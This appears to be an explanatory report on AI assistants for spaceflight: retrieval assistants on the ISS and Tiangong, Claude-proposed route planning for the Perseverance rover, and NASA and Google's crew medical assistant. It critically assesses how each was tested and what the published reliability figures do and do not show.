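Bensch and colleagues want to improve retrieval. ISS procedures are mostly lists of short steps, with pictures and references to other procedures. If a repair begins with "Perform power-down 2.3", a search for the repair may not find procedure 2.3, because the wording of that procedure has little in common with the search query.

One proposal is to store the material in a knowledge graph, in which each item is a node and each relation between two items is an edge. The repair would have an edge to procedure 2.3, so software that finds the repair can follow the edge and also fetch the power-down steps. Nodes can also stand for pictures or live telemetry, which plain text retrieval doesn't handle well. A multimodal model would write descriptions of the pictures so the assistant can search for them.

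The assistant would show the astronaut its answer together with the passages and graph items it had used. These "backlinks" make it possible to check an answer, but somebody still has to do the checking. Oliver Bensch therefore overstates their value when he argues, in Universe Today's *Astronauts on Long Missions Will Need Personal AI Assistants*, that they ensure reliable answers because astronauts can verify the information. Ordinary retrieval can provide links too, as his team notes in its paper. The graph's main advantage is that it brings in related documents.

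The graph can also contain mistakes. If software builds it from manuals and misses a reference, the assistant will not find the power-down procedure by following edges. Links should open the approved original, because an astronaut who checks an answer against a model-written summary is comparing one model's output with another's. Bensch and colleagues would also let astronauts correct the graph when an answer is wrong. Mission control could check the changes afterwards, but until it did, a mistaken correction would look like any other source.

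Bensch, Bensch and colleagues (2024) propose an offline checklist assistant called CORE in *AI Assistants for Spaceflight Procedures*. It would display steps through augmented reality, which lays computer graphics over the astronaut's view. They also suggest connecting it to METIS, the Mars assistant that monitors telemetry. These are designs, and the group argues that they would be reliable based on how they would work, not on measured error rates.

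### Checking an answer against its source

Suppose an astronaut asks how to change the filter in an air unit. The invented procedure 7.4, revision C, applies to units with serial number 20 or higher:

1. Switch off the fan at panel 3.
2. Wait five minutes for the heater to cool.
3. Open the four latches and slide out the filter.
4. Insert the new filter with the arrow pointing towards the fan.
5. Close the latches and switch on the fan.

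The assistant tells her to switch off the fan at panel 3, open the latches, replace the filter with the arrow pointing towards the fan, close the latches and switch the fan on again. It adds a link to procedure 7.4, where she can check the panel number and the direction of the arrow. If the model had made up a different panel, she would see the mistake.

But the assistant has left out step 2, and she may burn her hand. Checking the answer sentence by sentence will not reveal this, because the procedure supports everything in it. Two separate measures show the problem:

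support = statements in the answer that the source backs / all statements in the answer

coverage = required steps that appear in the answer / all required steps in the source

Here support is 100%, but coverage is 4/5, or 80%. To notice the missing step, the astronaut has to check the answer against the whole procedure, and by then she might as well follow the procedure itself. If the link opens only the passages the model used, she may not see step 2 at all.

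Software can catch this omission more easily than she can. If the model has to give the number of each step, a simple program can report that step 2 is missing. A safer design would let the model choose the procedure and have ordinary software display its steps word for word. The astronaut would lose the convenience of a summary, but that seems reasonable for hazardous work.

An assistant can quote every step of a procedure exactly and still give the wrong instructions if the procedure is for different hardware. Suppose the unit on a ship has serial number 14, but the assistant quotes a procedure for older units, which have the fan switch on panel 6. The answer could send a crew member to the wrong switch. If the answer links to a list of the units the procedure covers, she can discover the error by checking the serial number on the unit in front of her. A knowledge graph could link each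 procedure to the units it covers so that software rejects a mismatch, but this check would fail if someone had replaced the unit without updating the record.

### Language models on space stations

In summer 2024 the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) ran a document assistant on the ISS. The developers wanted astronauts to be able to search repair manuals by asking questions. Booz Allen (2024) believes it was the first LLM in space. According to SpaceNews, the model had been running since mid-July on HPE's Spaceborne Computer-2. HPE (2024) had sent up an updated version of the computer that January.

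Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space* explains that the company made the application small enough by using an inverted index instead of a vector database, which would have used too much power. Like the index of a book, an inverted index lists the passages in which each word occurs. A search for "pump" and "filter" returns the passages on both words' lists. The method needs little computing and can match part numbers exactly, which embeddings often can't. In its simplest form, though, it would miss a manual that uses the term "carbon dioxide removal unit" when the astronaut types "scrubber".

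In its announcement, the company says its team repeated a payload experiment four times with new queries and got "repeatable responses". This supports the claim that the application worked in orbit, but the announcement gives no accuracy figure, and repeatable responses can still be wrong. The company describes use by astronauts as a future aim.

Booz Allen later sent the application a software patch of only 22 kilobytes. In Booz Allen's *Large Language Models in Space—and Beyond*, the engineer who led the work claims that the patched model "has eliminated false responses and hallucinations" and now includes references to documents. HPE's chief scientist also vouches for the improvement, but HPE supplied the computer and was a partner in the project. Neither gives the number of test questions or the error rate before and after, and without them the claim means little. If a model makes no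 errors on n independent, representative questions, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 questions this is about 14%. Bringing it down to 1% takes roughly 300 questions without an error. Before the patch, the application only found and displayed a sentence. After the patch it could summarise, which added a new risk because a summary can leave out a step.

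The successor, Space Llama, uses a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.2 on the same computer. Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025) reports that its developers want it to replace paper documents on the station and reduce the need for instructions from the ground. Reim, in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station*, reports a test on 24 April 2025 in which the companies found the system "fully functional" and placed it at level 8 of 9 on the technology readiness scale, which measures how close a technology is to use in real missions. Social Media Today quotes Meta's claim that tasks which had taken minutes now took just over a second. Neither the readiness level nor the speed measures how often the system's answers are correct.

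Space Llama is the latest language model on the ISS listed in HPE's timeline of the programme, but the timeline does not show whether the model is still in use. The newest entry, from February 2026, is about a different computer, which HPE has installed in a lunar rover due to launch in late 2026.

Astronauts on China's Tiangong station have used an onboard assistant, Wukong, to prepare for dangerous work. China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong* reports that Zhejiang Laboratory and the China Astronaut Research and Training Center developed it. A cargo ship brought dedicated computing hardware for it. The day before a spacewalk, Chen Dong and Wang Jie asked Wukong for the work schedule, and it replied with links and guidance (China Daily, 2025). Wukong isn't fully independent of Earth, because it combines the model on the station with one on the ground that provides deeper analysis.

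The evidence that Wukong's answers were good comes from its users and operator. Wang called the content "highly comprehensive", and a staff member at the astronaut centre told China Daily that the system had run stably for a month and received positive feedback from the crew. A user's impression that an answer is comprehensive is weak evidence that it is complete, because omissions are hard to spot without the full procedure.

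By April 2026 an ISS crew was also using an onboard LLM for paperwork. In Mail.ru's *ИИ впервые в космосе*, the cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov describes a model that works without servers on the ground, records communication sessions and drafts messages and reports. Its developers adapted it to noise, abbreviations and conversations that mix Russian and English. He calls it the first LLM that crew members have used on board the ISS. His claim is compatible with the earlier ones because Booz Allen describes tests by its own team and NealAI's model was on the ground. An error in a log is less urgent than one in a repair instruction, but it can cause problems later if another assistant retrieves that log as a source.

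## Planning the Perseverance rover's drives with a language model

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December across the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars, following routes proposed by Anthropic's language model Claude. Claude produced waypoints and commands for a vehicle, unlike the document assistants, which answered questions. This was still decision support, because engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reviewed and edited the plans before sending them to the rover.

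### Why planners have to get a route right in advance

Human rover planners study images from orbit and from the rover's own cameras, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) defines waypoints as fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Planners usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. They send the plan through NASA's deep-space network, and the rover carries it out on its own.

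The planners cannot correct a bad route in time. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the one-way signal delay at about 20 minutes. The drive on 10 December took two and a half hours, at an average of 98 metres per hour. If the rover had sent a picture of soft sand ahead and a planner had immediately ordered it to stop, the order would have reached Mars about 40 minutes after the picture left. By then the rover could have driven another 66 metres. Planners do not watch drives live, so they would have found out about the sand even later.

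The worst outcome is the loss of the rover. In 2009 the rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*).

People choose Perseverance's destination, but the rover does some of the planning itself with software called AutoNav. *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) explains that the rover takes pairs of images with its navigation cameras and computes a three-dimensional view of the ground ahead. It then picks arcs that avoid rocks and steep patches, all without stopping.

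*Roving on the Edge*, a paper by JPL engineers (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), describes the rover's driving modes and covers the period up to 21 December 2025. It reports that by sol 1710 (a sol is a Martian day), the rover had covered 75% of its distance in a mode in which it steers around obstacles and "keepout zones" that planners mark beforehand. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth without using its own analysis of the terrain. The paper also gives a figure of over 90% for autonomous driving, apparently on a different count.

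AutoNav can't plan very far ahead because it works from the rover's own viewpoint, so it may choose a smooth path that leads to a dead end behind a ridge. Waypoints prevent this by adding the view from above, and JPL gave Claude the task of choosing them.

### From orbital images to rover commands

JPL's engineers first collected data and experience from years of driving the rover and supplied them to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having the model write and run software. For the route itself, Claude received images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and slopes from digital elevation models, which are grids of terrain heights. The slope between two points follows from their heights:

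slope angle = arctan(difference in height / horizontal distance)

A path that climbs 3 metres over a horizontal distance of 10 metres has a slope of 16.7°. If the true climb is 2.8 metres, the slope is 15.6°. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav's slope limit was 16°, so a 20 cm error in the elevation model would have made this path appear too steep when it was within the limit. An average over 10 metres can also hide a steep step in the middle.

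Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples in the orbital images. It then built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised the route and revised the waypoints. This self-criticism could catch a segment that ran through a boulder field Claude had already marked. But Anthropic mentions no new terrain data for this step, so Claude would probably still have missed a ripple too faint to see in the images, however often it reviewed the route.

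Finally, Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that JPL developed for the earlier Mars Exploration Rovers. It is based on XML, which labels each piece of data so that a program can read it. Software can easily reject a command with a missing label or coordinate, but a well-formed command can still send the rover to the wrong place.

Most of these details come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and has an interest in making its contribution look large. JPL confirms that Claude models analysed the orbital images and slope data and generated a continuous path with waypoints, but does not mention the ten-metre segments, the self-criticism or who wrote the commands in its announcement.

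### Simulating the commands

Before sending the plan, JPL engineers tested the drive commands on a digital twin of the rover. NealAI's developers had instead used digital twins to test a chat assistant's answers. JPL and Anthropic both report that the rover check covered more than 500,000 variables. JPL says its purpose was to ensure that the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

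Anthropic says the mission uses the simulation every day, so it is probably Surface Simulation (SSIM), which the Perseverance and Curiosity teams use daily to verify commands, according to *Vandi Verma*, JPL's profile of the engineer who developed it. SSIM has "flight software in the loop", which means the real rover software runs against a simulated rover. This kind of test can show that the software would reject a command, that two commands conflict, or that the planned path would tilt the rover too far.

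The figure of 500,000 sounds more reassuring than it should. It counts the quantities that the simulation tracked, such as motor states and positions, and many of these depend on each other. They also depend on the description of the ground that the simulation uses. The effect is easiest to see with wheel slip:

slip = 1 − (distance the rover moves / distance its wheels roll)

Ten metres of wheel travel moves the rover nine metres at 10% slip but only 60 cm at 94% slip, a level Perseverance exceeded on a sandy slope at Midtoya. If a simulation uses 10% where the real value is 94%, the projected position will be wrong, and so will every variable that depends on it. None of these values will look abnormal, because they will all be consistent with the same false assumption.

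JPL also tests driving software on a physical double of the rover on Earth. Its engineers had removed motors from the double for endurance tests, so they could not finish testing a software update before Perseverance began using it in August 2025. They kept the untested driving features switched off on Mars until they had tested them. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports driving Claude's routes with this double, and an Earth test site could not have reproduced the exact terrain.

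### What the engineers changed, and why

According to Anthropic, the engineers who reviewed the routes found that "only minor changes were needed". In the one example it gives, the rover drivers divided the route more precisely than Claude had at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. They could do this because pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did.

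The detail conflicts with JPL's statement that the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on", because human planners also rely on pictures from the ground. The two accounts are consistent only if JPL meant that Claude's inputs were among the sources planners use, not that it had all of them.

The annotated map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows a second human contribution. The rover's drivers set the opening stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using images the rover had taken of the surface ahead. Buntz's wording, that NASA planned the drives "with the help of" AI-generated waypoints, is closer to what happened than JPL's description of a route created "without the input of human route planners".

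Human review led to a useful correction at the corridor because the engineers had better information about that spot than Claude did, as well as experience. If they had looked only at the orbital images, they might well have approved Claude's version. Giving the model the ground-level pictures too should produce a better first draft, though reviewers would then have less information that the model lacked.

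The rover can photograph the area around its starting point in detail, but distant ground appears small and hills may hide it, so the reviewers probably relied mostly on orbital data for the far end of a 246-metre route. An orbital map that JPL uploaded to the rover in December 2025 for another purpose had pixels 50 cm wide, too coarse to show the shape of a rock smaller than that. Claude may have worked with sharper images, but they too would not show the shape of rocks smaller than a pixel.

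"Minor" is also Anthropic's description. Neither organisation has published the original waypoints next to the edited ones for both drives, or counted the changes. Moving a waypoint slightly can matter a great deal if it keeps a wheel out of soft sand.

### Avoiding hazards during the drive

Claude's waypoints left the exact path of each wheel to the rover's self-driving software. An animation of the second drive in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing several possible paths as it moves, using a height map that it builds from its own data. NASA's map also marks "keep-in zones", which the software's route must stay inside. A wide zone gives the rover room to go around an unexpected rock, while a narrow one keeps it away from dangerous ground that its software may not recognise but could leave it with no permitted way forward.

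AutoNav was the first check to use pictures taken along the whole route, so it could find a boulder missing from the orbital data even if Claude, the simulation and the engineers had all missed it. But AutoNav mainly judges the shape of the ground, and smooth sand can look safer than firm ground with a few stones on it. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that geometry alone does not fully capture how a vehicle interacts with the terrain, including the chance that it slips.

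According to a technical paper quoted by IFLScience, AutoNav's planner allows for some slipping by enlarging the area around each wheel when it checks for collisions. If the rover slides a little sideways, it should still miss a nearby rock. This margin does not stop the wheels from sinking.

The rover detects slip with visual odometry, which compares successive images to measure how far it has actually moved. Perseverance has used this method for more than 99% of its driving. If the wheels roll much further than the images indicate, the rover can stop. Unlike the earlier checks, this one measures traction directly, but only after the rover has driven onto the loose ground.

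Visual odometry needs visible features to track. It has worked 99.83% of the time over the mission, but 42% of its failures occurred on one 75-metre stretch of bland terrain in late 2024. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to reliability in the places where the method is most likely to fail. After two drives there stopped with faults, planners disabled the normal protection for the third and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They accepted the risk because the ground was firm and the rover's design specifications indicated that it could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress.

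### When the terrain data are wrong

The checks differ mainly in the information they use about the ground. This comparison assumes a source for the simulation's terrain, because neither JPL nor Anthropic specifies one.

| Check | Information about the ground | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's self-criticism | Orbital images and slopes | A path through a hazard it had marked | Hazards that the images do not show |
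| Simulation | Probably a terrain model based on earlier data | Invalid commands, excessive tilt on the modelled ground | Ground that differs from the model |
| Engineers' review | Orbital images and pictures from the rover | Ripples and rocks visible near the rover | Distant or hidden hazards |
| AutoNav | Camera images during the drive | Rocks, steps and steep slopes | Loose soil with a harmless shape |
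| Slip measurement | The rover's real movement | Loss of traction | Soft ground that the wheels have not reached |

AutoNav has a good chance of finding a large rock that is missing from the orbital data. But if the data make loose soil look firm, no check before the drive is likely to reveal the error, and the first sign may be the wheels spinning. The rover can then stop, but it may already be stuck.

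Human planners have made this kind of mistake. In autumn 2024 Perseverance began climbing out of the crater along a slope called Summerland Trail. Maimone and colleagues report that the team expected an easy climb, because the hill was only moderately steep and looked much like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. The soil was far looser, and many drives stopped with faults even after planners raised the slip limits.

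The planners noticed rocks showing through the surface on the northern side of the hill and guessed that the wheels would grip better there. They drove the rover across backwards and at an angle to the slope, and it eventually reached the top. The terrain resembled places where driving had been easy, so a language model trained or instructed on past drives could make the original mistake too, as could a reviewer who compared the model's route with those drives.

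*Learning to Drive on Mars* proposes narrowing this gap with a model that judges which ground a rover can cross. The researchers collected records of about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving, covering 45 km, with camera images and measurements of tilt and slip. They trained the model on these records and tested it on a similar rover on Earth. A planner that used such predictions could avoid some slippery ground, although the predictions would be least certain on soil unlike any in the records.

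The rover can also drive into a hazard marked on an accurate map if its estimate of its own position is wrong. A planner may draw a keepout zone around a patch of soft sand, but if the estimate is off by two metres, part of the sand will lie outside the zone. AutoNav may then drive across that sand because its surface is smooth.

JPL has been developing a way for the rover to correct its position by matching its pictures to an orbital map. The team ran the full procedure successfully on 2 February 2026, after both AI-planned drives. The processor that runs the procedure has faulty memory, so the software repeats the calculation and accepts a result only if two runs agree to within about 10 cm. The first run failed because of a memory problem, and the next two gave identical positions. Repeating the calculation protects against random memory errors, but an error in the map could affect both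 runs in the same way.

### Planning time and later use

Both drives succeeded, but two drives are far too few to estimate how often the whole arrangement would fail. They also do not show how good Claude's waypoints were on their own, because people had edited the routes and AutoNav chose the detailed path. NASA's map shows that the planned and actual routes differed on 10 December but does not explain why. A fairer test would have planners and the model draw routes over the same ground, with reviewers judging the unedited routes without knowing which ones the model had drawn.

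The two AI-planned drives were valuable because they showed that a model's waypoints could pass through the normal process of simulation, review and transmission. Their distances are not evidence of better planning. The drives made up only about 1% of the 42.3 km Perseverance had covered by then, and the rover had already driven 411.7 metres in one sol with human planners in June 2025.

The main promised benefit is speed. Anthropic writes that JPL's engineers estimate Claude will cut route-planning time in half. Buntz credits the estimate to both NASA and Anthropic, but JPL gives no such figure in its announcement and mentions only reducing the operators' workload in future. Anthropic does not say how many hours planning normally takes, or whether the estimate includes preparing the model's inputs and checking its output. For example, if drawing a route took two hours and reviewing it took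 one, halving the drawing time would save a third of the total, but an extra hour of review would cancel that saving.

Maimone and colleagues report that the JPL team that operates the rover's driving, arm and sampling systems lost 25 members, or 53.2% of its size, during the period they cover, and could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Faster planning would help the people who remain. But the corridor correction depended on experienced drivers who knew what to look for in a ground-level image, and Anthropic also lists less training time as a benefit. If new planners draw fewer routes by hand, they may find it harder to spot a bad route.

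NASA does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since December 2025, and there is still no technical paper on the two demonstrations. Maimone and colleagues' paper covers both dates but does not discuss the demonstrations. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, October 2026) described the team as still exploring generative tools that would propose ways to steer AutoNav.

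## The medical assistant for crews without a doctor

NASA's Human Research Program and Google developed a prototype medical assistant called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA), which its developers first called "Doc in a Box". To check it, NASA borrowed an examination from medical schools, because no replica of a human body is accurate enough to try out a treatment for a sick astronaut. JPL, by contrast, could run Claude's drive commands on a software replica of the rover before sending them to Mars.

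### Who would use it

An ISS crew gets most of its medical care from Earth. *The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system for earth-independent medical operations* (Russell, Burian and colleagues, 2023) describes how a flight surgeon, a doctor at a console in Houston, holds a weekly conference with each astronaut and can call in specialists. On the station, one astronaut serves as crew medical officer, usually a non-physician with about 40 hours of medical training.

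Sending a doctor to Mars would help, but Russell and colleagues put the number of medical conditions relevant to spaceflight at over 100 and argue that even two or three physicians would lack the expertise for all of them. The doctor could also fall ill or be injured. Giving the other crew members more medical training would leave them less time to prepare for spacewalks and repairs. In *Enabling Human Space Exploration Missions Through Progressively Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)*, Levin, Steller and colleagues (2023) therefore expect ground teams to keep handling screening, planning and prevention while the crew takes over more of the treatment.

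Russell and colleagues also estimated the benefit of better medical skills by simulating a 26-month mission with crews at different skill levels. When the crew had roughly the skills of today's medical officers, the simulation produced up to three deaths, and raising the crew to the level of an experienced physician cut that figure by at least 34%. Skill in diagnosis and decision-making made more difference than manual skill, which favours an adviser over, say, a surgical robot. But the simulation did not include an assistant, so it doesn't show whether software can help someone with 40 hours of training make decisions like a physician. The method had also not been peer reviewed.

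The assistant would support the medical officer or a flight surgeon, according to *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025). How much the medical officer decides alone would depend on the radio link. *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale that ends in a complete blackout, when Mission Control is uninformed and the medical officer makes the decisions and is responsible for them. The assistant's advice would therefore matter most when no doctor could correct it.

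### How the assistant works

NASA and Google fine-tuned an openly available LLM on space medicine material, according to *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* by Ejenta, a health monitoring company that supplied part of the system. Fine-tuning trains a model further, adjusting its parameters so that the new knowledge becomes part of the model. It doesn't give the medical officer a source passage to compare with the answer, as retrieval does.

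The developers also want the assistant to consult outside sources. A diagram by Garcia and colleagues includes medical evidence, drug databases and the sensors that monitor the cabin's life support. Le (2026) reports in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* that NASA is arranging to use UpToDate, a clinical reference for doctors.

Several LLM agents divide the work. Some are named after hospital roles, such as nurse and lab technician, and another is a manager. Together they follow the order of a doctor's visit. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025, slides) gives this order as history, physical examination, differential diagnosis and plan of care. A differential diagnosis lists the possible causes of a patient's symptoms,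 usually with the most likely or most dangerous first.

The medical officer can type to the assistant, and later versions also process images. Garcia and colleagues list spoken conversation as another addition for the version on portable hardware. Speaking leaves both hands free for the patient, but speech recognition can get numbers wrong, so the officer should see any dose in writing before giving it.

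The model has changed during the project. Nelson and colleagues report using Llama 3.1 for their examination but do not say whether it was the version with 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. To fit the assistant on portable hardware, Garcia and colleagues replaced OpenBio, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, with a Mistral model with 24 billion. This cuts the memory required by about two-thirds, but scores from one version of the assistant may not hold for the next.

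### From flank pain to a treatment

In a September demonstration at Johnson Space Center, probably in 2025, the assistant guided a person playing the medical officer through a simulated case of flank pain (pain in the side between the ribs and the hip). Ejenta reports that the assistant helped collect diagnostic data, assisted with an ultrasound scan for a kidney stone, and recommended treatment options.

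In a hypothetical case that illustrates these steps, an astronaut on the way to Mars wakes with severe pain in her left flank. The medical officer, an engineer, reports this to the assistant, which tells him to ask when the pain began, whether it comes in waves, whether it spreads to the groin and whether she has had a fever. Pain that comes in waves and spreads to the groin suggests a kidney stone, while pain that gets worse when she twists would fit a strained muscle better.

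Next he takes her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and tests her urine. Blood in the urine supports the diagnosis of a stone but does not prove it. The assistant now puts a stone at the top of its list and a kidney infection second, and guides him through the scan. A swollen kidney would suggest that a stone is stopping the urine from draining, but a normal scan would not rule out a small one.

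If she has a small stone and no infection, a reasonable plan is pain relief, fluids and waiting for the stone to pass, with another check if she develops a fever. If the kidney is both blocked and infected, she needs antibiotics and somebody has to drain the kidney quickly. This is an emergency even in a hospital. *Exploration Medical Capability Medical Scenarios* (Nusbaum, 2021) gives an impacted stone that leads to a life-threatening infection as a plausible worst case for a deep-space mission.

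Suppose the patient took paracetamol for a headache two hours earlier. Her temperature is normal because the drug has lowered her fever, and her urine test looks clean because the infected urine is trapped behind the stone. If the assistant's questions don't cover what she has taken, it may recommend fluids and rest. That advice fits all the information it has, and the medical officer has no obvious reason to doubt it.

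Access to the patient's record and the ship's medicine log could prevent this mistake. But Ejenta says the prototype does not use personal health information, so the demonstration could not show how well the assistant handles an astronaut's own history.

### An examination from medical school

In an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), medical trainees move through timed stations. At many of them, an actor plays a patient from a script, and an examiner marks what the trainee asks, does and concludes. All the trainees meet the same patients, so their marks are comparable.

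Nelson and colleagues place this examination on a four-step scale of clinical skill. Multiple-choice questions test whether someone knows the facts, and written cases test whether they can apply them. The OSCE tests whether they can do this in a simulation. Only the top step covers what a doctor does at work and what happens to the patients. Passing an OSCE is therefore stronger evidence of clinical skill than a good score on a written medical benchmark, but it still tests people under artificial conditions.

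NASA kept the scripted cases and the physician examiners but replaced the candidate. According to Nelson and colleagues' abstract for the same work, a volunteer played the crew medical officer and worked through each case with the assistant. The graders compared the assistant's recommendations with the decisions of expert clinicians. Their criteria included the accuracy and speed of the diagnosis and the suitability of the treatment.

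Using a volunteer is a good choice because it can expose failures that a written test would miss. The volunteer may press in the wrong place, describe a rash badly or leave out a symptom that seems unimportant. Experiments with the public have found that people can make mistakes when using a medical chatbot that performs well on its own. However, NASA does not describe the volunteer's medical training, which matters because a paramedic might correct a poor instruction without noticing, while an engineer might follow it.

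### What the percentages measure

Nelson and colleagues list 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain under the heading "Scores", but do not define these figures. Most likely, the three graders awarded points on a rubric and each percentage is the share of points earned, perhaps averaged across graders.

Journalists have described these results less carefully. The Jerusalem Post calls the figures "physician-rated diagnostic accuracy", which sounds as if the assistant correctly diagnosed 88 of 100 ankle injuries. But Nelson and colleagues describe only three cases, each with one main complaint, and the rubric also covered treatment. Kelly writes of trials on "a wide range of medical scenarios", though published scores exist only for these three.

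An assistant can score well on a rubric and still make a dangerous error. For example, an assistant that completed 22 of 25 equally weighted items in an ankle case would score 88%. The three missed items could be minor questions about how the accident happened, or they could be checking the blood supply to the foot, asking about drug allergies and saying when to look at the ankle again. Medical schools sometimes make certain items compulsory, so that a candidate who misses one fails the station whatever the total. NASA has not said whether its rubric had any compulsory items, or what score would count as a pass.

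The assistant did worse on treatment than on diagnosis. Nelson and colleagues report this in their abstract without giving separate figures, and add that the assistant occasionally had trouble with complex cases that required more understanding of the context. A combined score could make the weakness in treatment look mild. For example, if diagnosis and treatment counted equally, the 74% reported for flank pain could reflect 90% on diagnosis and 58% on treatment.

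These remarks may not describe the same tests as the percentages. NASA received an earlier version of the abstract in September 2024, nine months before the conference where the scores appeared, and that version contains the same results in the same words. NASA called the results preliminary both times.

Three physicians did the grading: an anaesthesiologist who specialises in pain, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, and an internist who is also an astronaut. The last description fits David Hilmers, a former astronaut and co-author, so the grading may not have been fully independent of the project. Three graders are still better than the one team member who judged NealAI's answers.

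The correlations between the graders' scores ranged from 0.74 to almost 1, which Nelson and colleagues take as evidence of strong agreement. But correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, not whether they are the same. If one grader awards 90, 80 and 70 and another awards 60, 50 and 40, their correlation is 1, even though their scores differ by 30 points on every case.

A high correlation also means less when it is based on few scores. Two of the graders' marks correlated at 0.9996, which would be very surprising across dozens of separate marks but is easier to reach with only three case totals. If the correlations were calculated from three totals, two graders whose marks were unrelated would reach 0.74 or more about a quarter of the time.

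In a second presentation from the same conference, Garcia and colleagues report "77-88% accuracy vs. physician", a range that leaves out the 74% for flank pain. They may have used another model or another round of grading, but they don't explain the difference. They also write that modest-sized models gave accurate answers "without hallucinations", but again give no count. If that claim rests on one run of each of the three cases, the hallucination rate in similar cases could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

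The most useful figure NASA could have added is a comparison, on the same cases, between volunteers with the assistant and volunteers with only a medical checklist. Without it, readers can't tell whether a score of 74% is a large improvement on what an astronaut would achieve alone or no improvement at all. Nelson and colleagues also list "Prompt is EVERYthing" among their lessons. If small changes to the instructions can greatly affect the score, developers have to repeat the examination after each change.

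### Ultrasound without a specialist on the line

The evidence for ultrasound guidance is stronger because some of it comes from orbit. In *Autonomous Medical Officer Support (AMOS) Software Technology Demonstrations on the International Space Station (ISS)*, Ebert, Walton and colleagues tested software that teaches astronauts to scan the bladder and kidneys. AMOS displays fixed pages of text, pictures and video in a web browser; it is not a language model. The astronauts had no earlier training in these examinations and no contact with the ground during the scans.

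A sonographer on Earth later scored the images from 0 to 3, with 2 as the threshold for clinical use. For every view but one, the operators obtained at least one adequate image. They did best on the bladder and worst on colour Doppler images of the kidneys, which show blood flow and require more adjustments. One pair of astronauts scanned the right kidney again at the end of the session and did noticeably better.

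AMOS could not detect two operator mistakes because it had no access to the ultrasound image. One operator closed the examination after scanning the full bladder, and the machine opened the next one with the wrong settings. The operator did not check them, so the scan took much longer and the images were poorer. On another occasion, an operator accidentally pressed a button that reversed left and right. A model that received the live image could in principle warn the operator, and the astronauts suggested adding AI guidance.

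Ebert and colleagues also excluded one pair's results because the pair had not reviewed critical instructions properly. This is reasonable when testing how well the software teaches, but it makes the results less representative of an emergency, when a crew may well skip the instructions. The astronauts who did the scanning had 40 minutes set aside the day before to prepare.

CMO-DA adds live images and a diagnosis. Le reports that NASA connected a handheld Butterfly iQ3 ultrasound probe to the assistant and demonstrated real-time diagnosis during a simulated space mission, but gives no image scores or error rates. The volunteer patient presumably had healthy kidneys. If so, the demonstration could show that the assistant helps an untrained person get a usable image, but not that it recognises a kidney stone. One AMOS user likewise commented that the software worked well for routine scans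 but that diagnosis would require more help.

A doctor on Earth could still check many of these scans. One pair of astronauts took 73 minutes to scan both kidneys, while a crew on Mars would wait at most about 44 minutes for a question to reach Earth and the answer to return. If the link is working and has enough capacity, the flight surgeon could comment on the first images before the crew has finished. That delay would be too long for severe bleeding but acceptable for many kidney stones.

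### An offline version and a robot

Early versions of CMO-DA ran in the cloud and needed a connection to Earth. By June 2026, NASA was testing a version that runs entirely on local hardware, as Tarre (2026) reports in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*. The local version runs on a ground copy of the HPE computer on the ISS and uses RamaLama, an open-source tool backed by the software company Red Hat. One model handles the medical reasoning, and a vision-language model processes pictures of symptoms.

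RamaLama packs each model into a container, a sealed bundle of software that runs the same way on different machines. Red Hat says this makes the system reproducible and auditable. It should help investigators after an accident by letting them rebuild the version that gave bad advice, but it doesn't improve the advice. Red Hat has published no medical scores for the offline version. Tarre confirms that the assistant is not in operational use, and the next step is a demonstration to NASA's leadership.

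Google and NASA are also developing a robot that could help with the physical work. Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot que podría acompañar a los astronautas en sus viajes a Marte* (2026) describes a machine that would normally move cargo and organise tools but could help with medical care when necessary. Its developers train the models in Google's cloud and have the robot practise in simulation, after which the finished models can run on small local computers. Astronauts could eventually tell the robot to measure vital signs or do a simple ultrasound scan under the medical officer's control, according to 24tv.ua's *NASA залучає Google до розробки нового робота, який допомагатиме астронавтам на Марсі*.

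So far the robot has located and moved a medical bag, succeeding in 85% of its first laboratory trials, according to Kelly, who is quoted in TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions*. He does not give the number of trials. If there were 20, the true success rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%, and if there were 200, from about 79% to 90%.

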